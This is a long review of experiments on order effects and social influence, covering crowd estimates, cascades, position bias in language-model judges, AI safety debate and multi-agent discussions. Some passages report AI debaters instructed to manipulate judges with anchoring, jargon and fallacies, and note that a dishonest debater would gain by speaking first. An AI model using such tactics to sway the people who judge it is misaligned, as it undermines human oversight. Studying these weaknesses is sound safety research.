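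If everyone moved the same fraction of the way towards the others, the mean of an equal group would not change. It improved because more accurate people moved less, even when their answers were just as far from the ones they saw. Suppose the engineer who guessed 0.7 million adopts the group's average of 1.4 million and the other two keep their guesses. The average rises to about 1.63 million, close to the true 1.7 million. If she keeps her guess and the others adopt the average, it falls to about 1.17 million. In the experiment, the correlation between a person's error and the size of their revision was only 0.25, but this was enough to improve the mean modestly.

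The other 13 groups had one central person, whose answer everyone else saw and who saw the average of the other 39. These groups moved toward the central person's answer. The group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when her first answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. The first speaker in a discussion has a similar influence. It would have been hard to choose a reliable central person, because accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on another, with average correlations of 0.04 or less for both kinds of question.

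### What reconciles the two results

The two teams disagree partly because they count different things as harm. Both found that estimates converged. Lorenz and colleagues did not find that feedback made the group's average worse, and its error declined slightly. They base their claim of harm on the loss of diversity, the position of the truth relative to the estimates, and the students' confidence. Becker and colleagues found an improvement of about 11%, and an experiment with 24 groups of 12 per condition could easily miss an effect that small.

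The feedback in Zurich may also have helped by accident. Most guesses were too low and the ordinary mean was usually far too high, so showing students the mean pulled their guesses up towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues give this as a reason for the slight decline in error, and note that the feedback could have the opposite effect on other questions.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a mathematical model to show that social influence tends to help groups whose average starts far from the truth and to harm groups that start close to it. Granovskiy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from an experiment in which 188 students answered 36 questions about percentages. The students' guesses were too close to 50%. When the true answer was 90%, for example, the fitted average guess was about 67%. People far from the truth also tended to be nearer 50% than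 the rest of their group, so when they moved towards the others, the group's average moved away from 50% and towards the truth. The gain was small, and the model built on these results predicts no gain for unbiased groups.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) tested the role of initial estimates across four published experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with influence spread equally when the initial estimates on a question fitted a symmetrical bell curve, but better with some people having more influence than others when the estimates fitted a skewed distribution with a few very high guesses.

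Giving one person more influence can bring a group's estimate closer to the truth most of the time without reducing its average error. Suppose 49 people guess 100, one guesses 10,000, and the truth is 120. The plain average is 298. If one person chosen at random receives an extra third of the total weight, the estimate falls to about 232 when that person guessed 100, but jumps to about 3,532 when they guessed 10,000. The estimate improves 49 times out of 50, yet the average miss is 178 either way. Almaatouq and colleagues measured how often such a group would come closer to the truth, and acknowledge that other measures could favour a different arrangement. The median, which is 100 in this example, would avoid the problem.

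They also suggest that this might apply to Delphi. Talkative or persuasive people gain influence in an open discussion, while Delphi spreads it more equally. Whether Delphi beats discussion would then depend on the question, which may be why comparisons of the two do not all agree.

### Voting in turn without committing first

In all these experiments, people gave an independent answer before seeing anyone else's. Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt removed that step in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*. According to EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions with two possible answers, such as which of two shapes has the larger area. They answered one after another. In one condition, each person saw how many earlier participants had chosen each answer, and in the other they saw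 no one else's answers.

The main analysis covered 25 questions that most people got right when answering alone. Most people got the other five wrong. Separate online experiments used larger groups.

| Questions and groups | Correct majorities, earlier votes hidden | Correct majorities, earlier votes shown |
|---|---|---|
| 25 easier questions, laboratory | 179 of 200 (89.5%) | 160 of 200 (80.0%) |
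| 5 harder questions, laboratory | 35.0% | 57.5% |
| Harder questions, online groups of 15 | 37.7% | 37.1% |
| Harder questions, online groups of 100 | 9.0% | 30.0% |

On the easier questions, groups that saw earlier votes did worse in seven of the eight laboratory sessions and tied in the other. Individual votes were still more accurate when voters could see earlier votes, as the cascade model predicts.

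The harder questions show why herding can occasionally help. If most people get a question wrong on their own, a large independent vote will almost certainly be wrong too. When people vote in turn, a few early correct answers can lead later voters to choose correctly as well. The laboratory difference on these questions could be due to chance, but the difference in groups of 100 is unlikely to be.

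Frey and van de Rijt sorted the questions by how the independent voters had answered them, which slightly favours the independent groups on the easier questions and counts against them on the harder ones. Counting all 30 laboratory questions together avoids this problem. The independent groups then had 193 correct majorities out of 240 and the sequential groups had 183, a difference of about four percentage points. The harm from sequential voting therefore depends on how many of the questions most people get right.

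Their experiments do not directly test whether committing to an answer first would have prevented the harm, because no group voted independently and then revised. They rely on earlier studies for the claim that social information helps when people answer independently first.

### What an independent first answer can and cannot do

Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, compare the two procedures with a simple model. Each person's chance of choosing the right answer is a weighted average of their chance of being right alone and a number that depends on the share of the group that has chosen the right answer. People respond to that share more than proportionally. In the main version of the model, if 60% of the group favours an answer, someone relying only on the others would choose it about 69% of the time.

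Suppose people give equal weight to their own judgement and to the group, and 60% would be right alone. If they all answer independently and then revise together several times, the share of correct answers rises to 75%. But if only 40% would be right alone, it falls to 25%. Everyone learns from the first vote which answer most people believe, and revision strengthens that majority whether it is right or wrong. In a 2022 experiment with two-answer questions, described by Yang and Grenier, Becker and colleagues likewise found that influence tended to help when more than half the group started out right and to harm when fewer did.

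Voting in turn adds the risk of a cascade, in which later voters follow earlier ones to a wrong answer. In Yang and Grenier's simulations, groups reached the wrong answer less often when everyone updated at the same time than when people voted in sequence.

An independent first answer thus protects against a few unlucky early votes but not against a mistake that most members share. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of Delphi and found that the group's final accuracy depended heavily on how "tricky" a question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning was among participants who had said they were undecided. Forcing them to choose at the start might have made them harder to persuade, so asking for a first answer may work better if "undecided" is an option.

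### Cascades in the laboratory

Economists have tested the cascade model more directly with urn games, in which the experimenter controls how much each person knows. Each participant typically draws a coloured ball in private, sees the earlier participants' guesses, and then guesses which of two urns the ball came from. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, credit Anderson and Holt (1997) with the first experiment to document cascades. Hung and Plott (2001) then found that cascades also formed under different reward systems.

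However, people copy others less readily than the theory predicts. Weizsäcker (2010) combined the data from many such experiments and found that participants followed their own draw more often than was best for them, given how the others had actually behaved. Earlier players make mistakes, so a sensible player should trust them a little less than the theory implies, but participants discounted them even more than that.

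Later work has qualified the finding. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2013) used more data and a modified method, and found the same tendency, but smaller. De Filippis and colleagues (2022) found it only when a person's draw conflicted with what the others had chosen. Research on advice suggests the same tendency. Granovskiy and colleagues cite studies in which people estimating uncertain quantities would have been more accurate if they had moved further towards other people's answers.

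This stubbornness should make human cascades more fragile than those in the model. In the bridge example, a third engineer who follows her own test against two earlier verdicts is right only 30% of the time, but she gives later engineers a test result that copying would have hidden.

Frey and van de Rijt's online groups behaved as this suggests. In the groups of 100, early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, but wrong majorities persisted on difficult ones. Their model gives a similar result at one fairly strong level of influence. A wrong majority can sustain itself, with only 19% choosing the right answer, on a question that 40% of people get wrong alone, but not on one that 30% get wrong alone.

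People can also copy too much, particularly when they can't easily see that earlier choices depended on one another. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) had participants choose four at a time, with each group seeing what earlier groups had chosen. The second group had all seen the first group's choices, so anyone in the third group who added up all the earlier choices would count the first group's evidence several times. A fully rational player would correct for this by giving some earlier choices negative weight. Participants rarely did, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring their predecessors. Deliberators who move halfway towards every speaker make the same kind of error.

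Copying can help when evidence keeps arriving and everyone can see it. Agranov and colleagues had 606 people play urn games lasting 20 rounds, with a new draw for each player in every round. Groups of eight saw all the draws in one condition, and in another they also saw everyone's past guesses. The guesses added no information about the urn, but players who saw them chose the best answer more often. They relied on the guesses mainly when the draws were so evenly split that the leading colour was hard to make out, so they probably used them to check their own counting. The draws-only condition ran entirely online and half the sessions with guesses ran in a laboratory, but players behaved very similarly in both settings.

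When players saw only their own draws and the others' guesses, they still did better than people playing alone. Groups of eight did no better than groups of four, although they had twice as many draws between them. Larger groups did better when players could see all the draws.

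## Experiments on judges who read two sides in order

Order can sway a judge who never hears anyone else's opinion. The simplest case is a language model that grades two finished answers.

### Telling position bias from random inconsistency

A grader with no position bias can still fail a swap test, because language models usually generate text partly at random and may give different verdicts on the same prompt.

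Three hypothetical graders, A, B and C, each compare 100 pairs of answers. Grader A tosses a coin in the 40 pairs where the two answers are close. Grader B picks the second answer in 20 close pairs. Grader C picks the first answer in ten pairs of long texts and the second answer in ten pairs of short ones. Each grader picks the better answer in all other pairs.

| Grader | Same answer in both orders | First place both times | Second place both times | Verdict changes when the same order is repeated |
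|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin on 40 pairs | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Prefers second place on 20 pairs | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Prefers first place on 10 pairs, second on 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

All three graders are consistent on 80 pairs. The coin-tosser reaches 80 because two tosses match half the time, so 20 of its 40 close pairs look consistent by chance. Counting how often a grader prefers each position reveals the second grader's bias but not the third's, because the third's opposite biases cancel out. To tell the third grader from the coin-tosser, the experimenter has to repeat the pairs in the same order, which changes some of the coin-tosser's verdicts but none of the third grader's.

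The difference matters if the order isn't random. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one and always prints the new model's answer second. The second grader would then give the new model all 20 close pairs, whatever the quality of the answers. Randomising the order would give it about ten of them, which is fair on average, but the answers' quality would still have no influence on those 20 verdicts.

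In the summary comparisons described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 resembled the second grader, since nearly all its order effects favoured the later summary. Wang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, both cited by Kenton and colleagues, had already reported position bias in model judges in 2023.

### What seems to make the bias larger

*Pair Difficulty Matters* found that most verdicts that flip when the order is swapped concern texts of nearly equal rank. A judge with little reason to prefer either text may choose by position.

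Kenton and colleagues recorded whether each judge chose answer 1 or answer 2 and averaged the results. A judge with no position bias would average 1.5. Their judges' averages often differed from 1.5, and did so more when the judges read debates than under the other procedures, such as answering the question directly. This could be because a debate transcript is longer than a bare question, or because two copies of one model probably argue about equally well.

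There is also some evidence that weaker judges have a larger bias. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had six language models judge 68 debates about detective stories. The side that named the true culprit spoke first in half of the debates, so a perfect judge would side with the second speaker 50% of the time. Counting the models' published verdicts gives these shares:

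| Developer | Smaller model | Sided with second speaker | Larger model | Sided with second speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Mini | 76% | GPT-5.4 | 63% |

For each developer, the smaller model was further from an even split, but Google's models leaned towards the first speaker and the others towards the second. These figures are weaker evidence than a swap test, because the 68 debates cover only four stories and nobody repeated them with the speaking order reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro sided with the first speaker in all 34 debates about two of the stories and with the second speaker in 30 of the 34 about the other two. Its verdicts probably depended on the story, and speaking order may have had little effect.

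### Turn order and answer order in the 2024 experiments

Kenton and colleagues tested speaking order and reading order in debates between two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, called Alice and Bob. The judges were models of equal or lower ability. Alice's speech always came before Bob's in the transcript. With sequential turns, Bob could answer Alice's last argument, but she could not answer his. With simultaneous turns, neither could answer the other's last argument.

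Judges were about equally accurate under both arrangements, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant. But average accuracy is a poor measure of Bob's advantage from speaking last. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time when neither side has an advantage, and speaking last makes Bob ten percentage points more likely to win. Judges would then be right 80% of the time when Bob defends the truth and 60% when Alice does. If each defends it equally often, average accuracy is still 70%. Bob could therefore have won more often than he should have, even though sequential turns did not make judges less accurate on average.

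The second test concerned the order of the two answers. In an earlier debate experiment, Khan and colleagues (2024) had found position bias in model judges and recommended judging every question twice, once in each order, which doubles the number of judgments. They swapped the positions of the same speeches. Kenton and colleagues had the models hold a new debate in the reverse order, which also captures any effect of order on what the debaters write.

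Judging in both orders did not significantly change average accuracy. It slightly reduced the variance of the results, and the average position chosen stayed the same. This is expected, because a judge who picks the second side 60% of the time does so whether the experimenter randomises the order or uses both. Using both only ensures that the correct side comes second in exactly half the debates instead of roughly half.

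Kenton and colleagues concluded that randomising the order is enough. That is reasonable for estimating how well a procedure works over many questions. But it doesn't help someone who needs the right verdict on one question, because chance then only determines whether the bias favours the right answer or the wrong one.

Leaving the order fixed is worse. Khan and colleagues told Kenton and colleagues that the correct answer had always come first in their single-order experiments, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked more accurate than it was.

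### Does the second debater win more often?

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that counted wins in debates between four models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They debated 145 questions of opinion, most of them moral dilemmas, before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In the sequential version, every pair of models debated each question twice, with a different model opening each time, which gave 290 debates per pair.

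The second debater won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the time. Each model opened half the debates, so the advantage can't simply reflect a stronger model speaking second.

However, the result could reflect the side the second debater had to defend. Before each debate, the opener read a description of the judge and chose a side, and the other model took the remaining one. The researchers wrote the description to clash with the opener's own beliefs, and openers often took the side that suited the description instead of the one they believed. But the actual judge didn't have the personality described and was told to be objective.

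Suppose the question is whether a personal trainer should claim certifications she doesn't have. The opener believes she shouldn't, but reads that the judge admires people who bluff their way to success, so it argues that she should. The second debater is left with the easier side, that she shouldn't. The side itself seems to have strongly influenced Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts, since on average it chose the same one in 85.9% of its sequential verdicts on a question, regardless of who was arguing. Carro and colleagues also found that models persuade better when they argue for what they believe, which is another reason an opener that changed sides would lose.

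The experiment supports a second-debater advantage but can't show how much of that advantage came from speaking order. An experimenter would have to assign the sides and vary only who opens to measure that. Carro and colleagues did swap the sides in their simultaneous debates.

A similar doubt applies to the lopsided result in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025). In 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions, a jury of six AI judges gave the opposition the win about 70% of the time. Neither side could gain a strategic advantage from speaking last, because in each of the three rounds both sides wrote without seeing the other's current speech.

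If the jury read the proposition's speeches first, the opposition's lead could be a recency effect. But the motions may also have been easier to attack than to defend, even though Prasad and Nguyen had given each side an explicit burden of proof to make the contest fair. Judges may expect more proof from a side that wants to change something, just as mock jurors expect more from a prosecutor. With only six motions, two or three one-sided ones could produce much of the imbalance. The jury was also unreliable. Different models reached different verdicts on one debate, and the same model sometimes contradicted itself. Random inconsistency alone would have pulled the result towards 50%, so it can't explain the opposition's lead.

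### People who judged detective stories

Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one debate. The judges knew the story only from the debaters, two language models, one of which accused the true culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each debater first recounted facts that suited its case, then made its accusation, and finally answered its opponent's accusation. The judges had to open the six speeches in order but could go back to earlier ones. They earned a bonus for choosing the right side.

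Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates that the researchers had not manipulated, the figures were 75% and 32%. Across all the debates, judges sided with the first speaker about 61% of the time and were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Even the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

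Here the first speaker's advantage can't have come from a better chance to reply, so any effect of order must have come from the order in which the judge read the speeches. The models wrote their accusations independently, and each rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the other side's accusation, so neither side could adapt to the other's wording or final speech.

### Could the stories explain the gap?

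Liu and colleagues had the truthful side always speak first in two stories and always speak second in the other two. They argue that this balance lets them estimate the effect of position without confounding. It does ensure that speaking first did not always mean telling the truth. But if the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first were easier, judges would be more accurate on them even if order had no effect.

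The table compares the four stories. The figures for people come from the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The figures for models combine the six models' verdicts on all 17 debates about each story. The last two columns come from a website where readers of the full story vote on whether each suspect is guilty or innocent.

| Story | Truthful side spoke | People right | Models right | Readers who thought the culprit guilty | Readers who thought the innocent rival guilty |
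|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72% | 51% | 82% | 34% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 66% | 34% | 58% | 55% |
| Stolen trophy | Second | 51% | 71% | 88% | 25% |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 56% | 66% | 48% |

Of the four stories, people did best on the two in which the truth came first. If order had no effect and the order for each story had been chosen at random, this would still happen one time in six. Liu and colleagues report a probability below one in a thousand, but their calculation treats the 369 judgments as independent. More judges would make the accuracy estimate for each story more precise, but the experiment would still compare only four stories.

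The readers' votes are evidence against the idea that the truth-first stories were easier. Readers had little trouble with the quarterback and trophy stories and more with the briefcase and necklace stories, so each order had one easy story and one hard one. Readers found the necklace story hardest, yet debate judges got it right more often than the trophy story. This makes a first-speaker advantage more plausible.

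But a debate can change how hard a story is to judge. In the necklace story, the thief wore pointed heels that left marks in thick carpet, and the innocent colonel had large coat pockets. Of the 34 judges who explained their choice by physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with only 2 of the 13 who relied on who had the opportunity. A debater who points out the heel marks, whether early or late in the debate, may make the case much easier than it was for someone reading the whole story.

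On the same debates, the models were right 43% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 63% when it spoke second, almost the reverse of the human result. We can't tell from the existing data whether people tend to favour the first speaker and most of these models the second, or whether the two groups found different stories difficult.

A swap test, in which new judges read the four stories in the opposite order, would separate the effect of position from the effect of the story. Unlike most debates, this experiment was well suited to such a test. The rebuttals came only after both accusations and responded to summaries that were fixed in advance, so the researchers could have swapped the speeches within each stage and still had a coherent debate.

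### A deliberate anchor

Liu and colleagues also tried to create anchoring by having one side in some debates present a particular clue as the natural starting point for its accusation and return to it in its rebuttal. This moved verdicts towards that side by an estimated 9.2 percentage points. With only 74 judges in these debates, the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so the effect was not statistically significant.

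The other three techniques were longer arguments, professional jargon and logical fallacies. Their estimated effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant alone. All four techniques together moved verdicts by 8.6 points, which was significant. That figure may overstate the usual effect of such techniques, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of the six models towards the manipulated side and none away from it.

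The anchor was also a real clue from the story, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, so a judge who gave it weight was not necessarily making a mistake. The experiment tests whether repeating and emphasising a clue helps a debater, and doing so probably helps a little. Only 24 of the 74 judges could say which side had used the technique, and only 6 could also identify it.

Speaking first seems to have mattered about as much as any of these techniques. The first speaker won 61% of the time, about 11 points above an even split, compared with a gain of 8.6 points for the average manipulation. If the two effects simply add up, a manipulated side should win about 69% of the time when it speaks first and 48% when it speaks second, close to the observed 67% and 50%. If the effect of position is real, a dishonest debater would therefore want to speak first as well as use manipulation.

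### Why some judges favour the first speaker and others the last

These experiments measured different things under the name of order.

| Experiment | Judge | Could the second side answer the first side's latest speech? | What changed with order or role | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Several models | Only with sequential turns | No significant change in accuracy | An advantage for one debater can leave average accuracy unchanged |
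| Carro and colleagues | One model | Yes | Second debater won more often | Second debater may have had the easier side |
| Prasad and Nguyen | Six models | No | Opposition won more often | Motions may have been easier to attack |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 people | No | First speaker won more often | Only four stories, each with a fixed order |
| Liu and colleagues | Six models | No | Second speaker won more often | The same |

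A second speaker who can answer the first may gain the last-mover advantage that Kovařík and Carey proved, which does not depend on the judge's memory or attention. Among the experiments that counted wins, only Carro and colleagues' sequential debates let the second speaker answer the first, so a last-word advantage should be easiest to find there. These debates would be good evidence for that advantage if they did not have the problem with sides.

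Without that chance to reply, the outcome depends on how the judge reads. The judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment knew nothing about the case until the first speaker described it. That speaker chose which facts introduced the story, and the judges probably fitted later facts into that account. They could also reread the early speeches, which should weaken the recency effect that Engel and colleagues found in the Hans case and let first impressions count for more.

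Language models have the whole transcript available when they decide, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain their lean towards the second speaker. Their order preferences also appear to vary by model, since Google's models differed from the others. A result for one model judge is therefore a poor guide to another, and model judges may be poor substitutes for people in studies of which position has the advantage.

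### The judge's own first answer

A judge often has an opinion before either debater speaks. That opinion can act as an anchor if she holds it more firmly than her reasons justify.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge statements about COVID-19. Half of these judges broadly accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were sceptical of it. Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence rating. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, during which the judge could ask questions. The judge then answered again.

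Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges who began with the right answer were right about 85% of the time after the debate, compared with about 45% for those who began with the wrong one. If only the debate had mattered, the two groups would have ended up equally accurate.

The 40-point gap is too large an estimate of anchoring, though. A statement that misleads a judge at first may still mislead her after a debate, and some judges may have known more to start with. Either would produce a gap even if no judge gave undue weight to her own first answer.

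Confidence made wrong answers harder to correct. The table shows what happened to judges at each level of starting confidence.

| Confidence in first answer | Corrected a wrong first answer | Abandoned a right first answer | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 61.5% | 11.8% | 76.7% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 50.0% | 20.2% | 66.7% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 33.3% | 13.1% | 70.7% |

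Strongly confident judges were partly justified in keeping their answers. The figures imply that they were right about 70% of the time before the debate, compared with about 57% for the other judges. But the judges who began with the least confidence ended up the most accurate, which suggests that the confident judges gave their first answers too much weight.

The same judges who were slow to correct a mistake in a debate often gave up a correct first answer when they heard only one side. In another part of the experiment, one copy of GPT-4o argued unopposed for an assigned answer. When it argued for the wrong answer to judges who had begun with the right one, only 49.3% of them kept the right answer.

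*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared how well people and language models judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. One statement concerned whether an operational market for supersonic passenger flights once existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each statement. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

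The human improvement is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because the starting accuracy of 41.3% is worse than guessing between two options. Judges who discarded their first answers and tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so about half the gain could have come just from giving up bad first answers. The rest would have required learning something from the debate.

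The results for models varied. The researchers tested the models with no special instructions and with a true or false general belief written into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

| Judge | No added belief, before → after | True or false belief added, before → after | False belief only, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
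| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

When their instructions contained a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were even more likely to be wrong after the debate than before it. When the belief was true, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. It seems to have used the arguments from both sides to support the belief it already had. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its mistakes, but still gave the wrong answer in about four fifths of the debates where it started with a false belief.

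The comparison with people is not fair, because the people held their own beliefs, whereas the models were given theirs in instructions that remained in force throughout the debate. A model that kept the false belief may simply have been following those instructions, even though the result looks like very strong anchoring. Without the instructions, the models in the table were right at least 84.8% of the time before the debate, so they had far fewer mistakes to correct than the people did.

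AI judges are sometimes more accurate than people. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, AI judges given human-like personalities were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without personalities.

Both experiments also lack a group of judges who gave no answer before the debate, which would have been the best way to test whether stating an answer makes people hold on to it. Engel and colleagues did vary whether people gave an early verdict in the Hans case, and found that doing so had only a limited influence.

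Weak judges can also have the opposite problem of giving up correct answers too easily. When it had no added belief, Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was right 72.3% of the time before reading the debates but only 47.5% of the time afterward, slightly worse than chance.

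## Experiments on models that take turns in a group discussion

In a group discussion, each answer becomes part of what the next model reads, whereas a judge can read both sides without affecting what either one writes.

### Two weak models and one strong one

Xu and colleagues, whose three models settled on the wrong answer about the key, ran the same kind of discussion on a much larger scale. They formed ten groups from seven models by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Each group had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, which was always Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash. Each group answered 798 multiple-choice questions twice, once with the stronger model speaking first and once with it speaking last. The questions came from four tests: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and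 AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems). Each discussion lasted four rounds, which seemed enough because agreement and accuracy changed little after that in a pilot.

As before, the strong model's influence is its share of the disagreements that either model won. Suppose the strong and weak models give different answers alone on 50 questions, and the group ends up with the strong model's answer on 27, the weak model's on 18 and a third answer on 5. The strong model's influence is then 27 out of 45, or 60%. The comparison has to use answers given alone because a model may never mention its own answer in the discussion, as happened with the key. The measure does not depend on which answer is right.

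| Test | Strong model's influence when first | When last | Group's accuracy with strong model first | When last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.2% | 63.1% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.7% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

In all 40 combinations of group and test, the strong model had more influence when it spoke first. Accuracy was higher with the strong model first in 30 combinations, lower in eight and the same in two.

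The effect varied a lot in size. It was largest on SuperGPQA and smallest on the algebra problems, perhaps because a model can check an algebra solution line by line but can't check a half-remembered fact about engineering standards. The pair that discussed the key, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the largest difference between speaking orders. On SuperGPQA, the strong model's influence in that group was 80.5% when it spoke first and 22.0% when it spoke last, though the group's accuracy fell only from 50.5% to 46.5%.

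Speaking last reduced a strong model's influence less when the model was far ahead of its partners. At the average gap in ability, 21 percentage points of accuracy, speaking last lowered its influence by 21 points. For a pair whose gap was ten points wider, the estimated drop was about 17 points. The loss in accuracy from speaking last did not depend on the gap.

Order may have little effect on accuracy when no speaker is much more capable than the others. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a system whose supporting agents differ in their prompts and in how random their output is. Accuracy was 87.2% with these agents in their usual order and 86.9% when their order was shuffled for every question. Shuffling could still have changed individual answers, with about as many becoming right as becoming wrong.

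### First speaker or first majority

Xu and colleagues call their result a first-speaker bias, and compare it to a meeting in which a junior colleague speaks first and the senior ones never quite recover. But reversing the order also changes how many opposing answers a model has read before it speaks. A strong model that speaks last has already read two answers from copies of one model, and the second copy would probably have given the same answer even if it hadn't seen the first. When the strong model speaks first, it has read no opposing answers, and the first copy to reply has read only one.

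In the cascade model, two matching verdicts outweigh one private signal of similar quality, so a sensible latecomer follows them. The strong model may have been doing something similar. If it made a mistake, it was to count two copies as two opinions, but its prompt described them only as "other agents". It still prevailed in most disagreements when it spoke last.

Putting the strong model second would help separate the two explanations, because it would then have seen only one opposing answer. If it did nearly as well there as in first place, the early majority would explain most of the 21 points. Another test would pair one weak model with two strong ones and check whether the weak one does better when it speaks first. Xu and colleagues kept the two copies next to each other in both orders, so their data can't separate the explanations. It is safer to say they found an advantage for an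 early block of agreeing speakers than for the first speaker.

### Telling the strong model to hold out

Since the strong model gave in too easily when it spoke last, Xu and colleagues tried to make it more stubborn with prompts based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. They told models with low agreeableness to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided", and models with high agreeableness to accommodate the others and lean towards compromise. The prompts hardly affected how well models did alone.

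| Arrangement | Strong model's influence | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model last, told to accommodate | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Strong model last, weak ones told to resist | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Strong model last, no personality prompts | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong model last, weak ones told to accommodate | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Strong model last, told to resist | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Strong model last, told to resist, and weak ones told to accommodate | 71.4% | 67.2% |
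| Strong model first, no personality prompts | 79.8% | 68.8% |

When the strong model was told to resist, it regained nearly half of its lost influence and about 70% of the lost accuracy. Telling it to accommodate hurt more than telling it to resist helped, leaving the group of three at 61.3%, slightly below the strong model's 62.3% alone.

Giving the strong model more influence did not always make the group more accurate. If the strong model won every disagreement, and the discussion changed nothing else, the group would repeat the strong model's answers and score 62.3%. Even the group without personality prompts scored higher. The weak models are sometimes right when the strong one is wrong, and the group gains if they win those disagreements and lose the others. Making the weak models agreeable helps when they are wrong, but it also makes them give up correct answers. That probably explains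 why it raised the strong model's influence by nearly four points without changing accuracy.

The researchers also compared high and low extraversion and found no consistent difference. However, whichever side received an extraversion prompt lost three to four points of influence, whether the prompt was for a confident or a reserved manner. Both versions included instructions for how to present a change of answer "when you choose to revise", and mentioning revision may have been enough to encourage it.

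Naming a personality trait may also matter less than telling the model when to change its answer. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash with a shorter prompt that named the trait but gave no advice on when to change an answer. The strong model's influence was 82.7% with low agreeableness and 78.6% with high, a gap of four points. With the detailed prompts, the gaps for these models were 18 points on MMLU-Pro and 21 on GPQA. With the shorter prompt for low agreeableness, accuracy was 74.2%, no better than the 74.4% without any personality prompt.

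All of this requires knowing which model is stronger. Someone who knows that can let the stronger model speak first, which worked slightly better than any of the prompts.

### Answers that are already written

Zhang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, an advantage for answers that come last. In their main experiment, ten copies of one model answered a question independently. Each copy then received a list of the others' answers and could revise its own. The researchers put correct answers at the end of the list and compared the results with those from a fixed order. They tested nine models on logic puzzles, geometry questions and a set of 500 mathematics problems.

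The table gives some of the results. The column for majority voting gives a group's score when its members never see one another's answers. In the column headed "most popular last", the order depends only on how many copies agree.

| Model and task | Majority vote without discussion | Discussion, fixed order | Discussion, most popular last | Discussion, correct last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
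| Qwen2.5-7B, logic | 60.2% | 70.4% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, logic | 82.4% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 90.4% |
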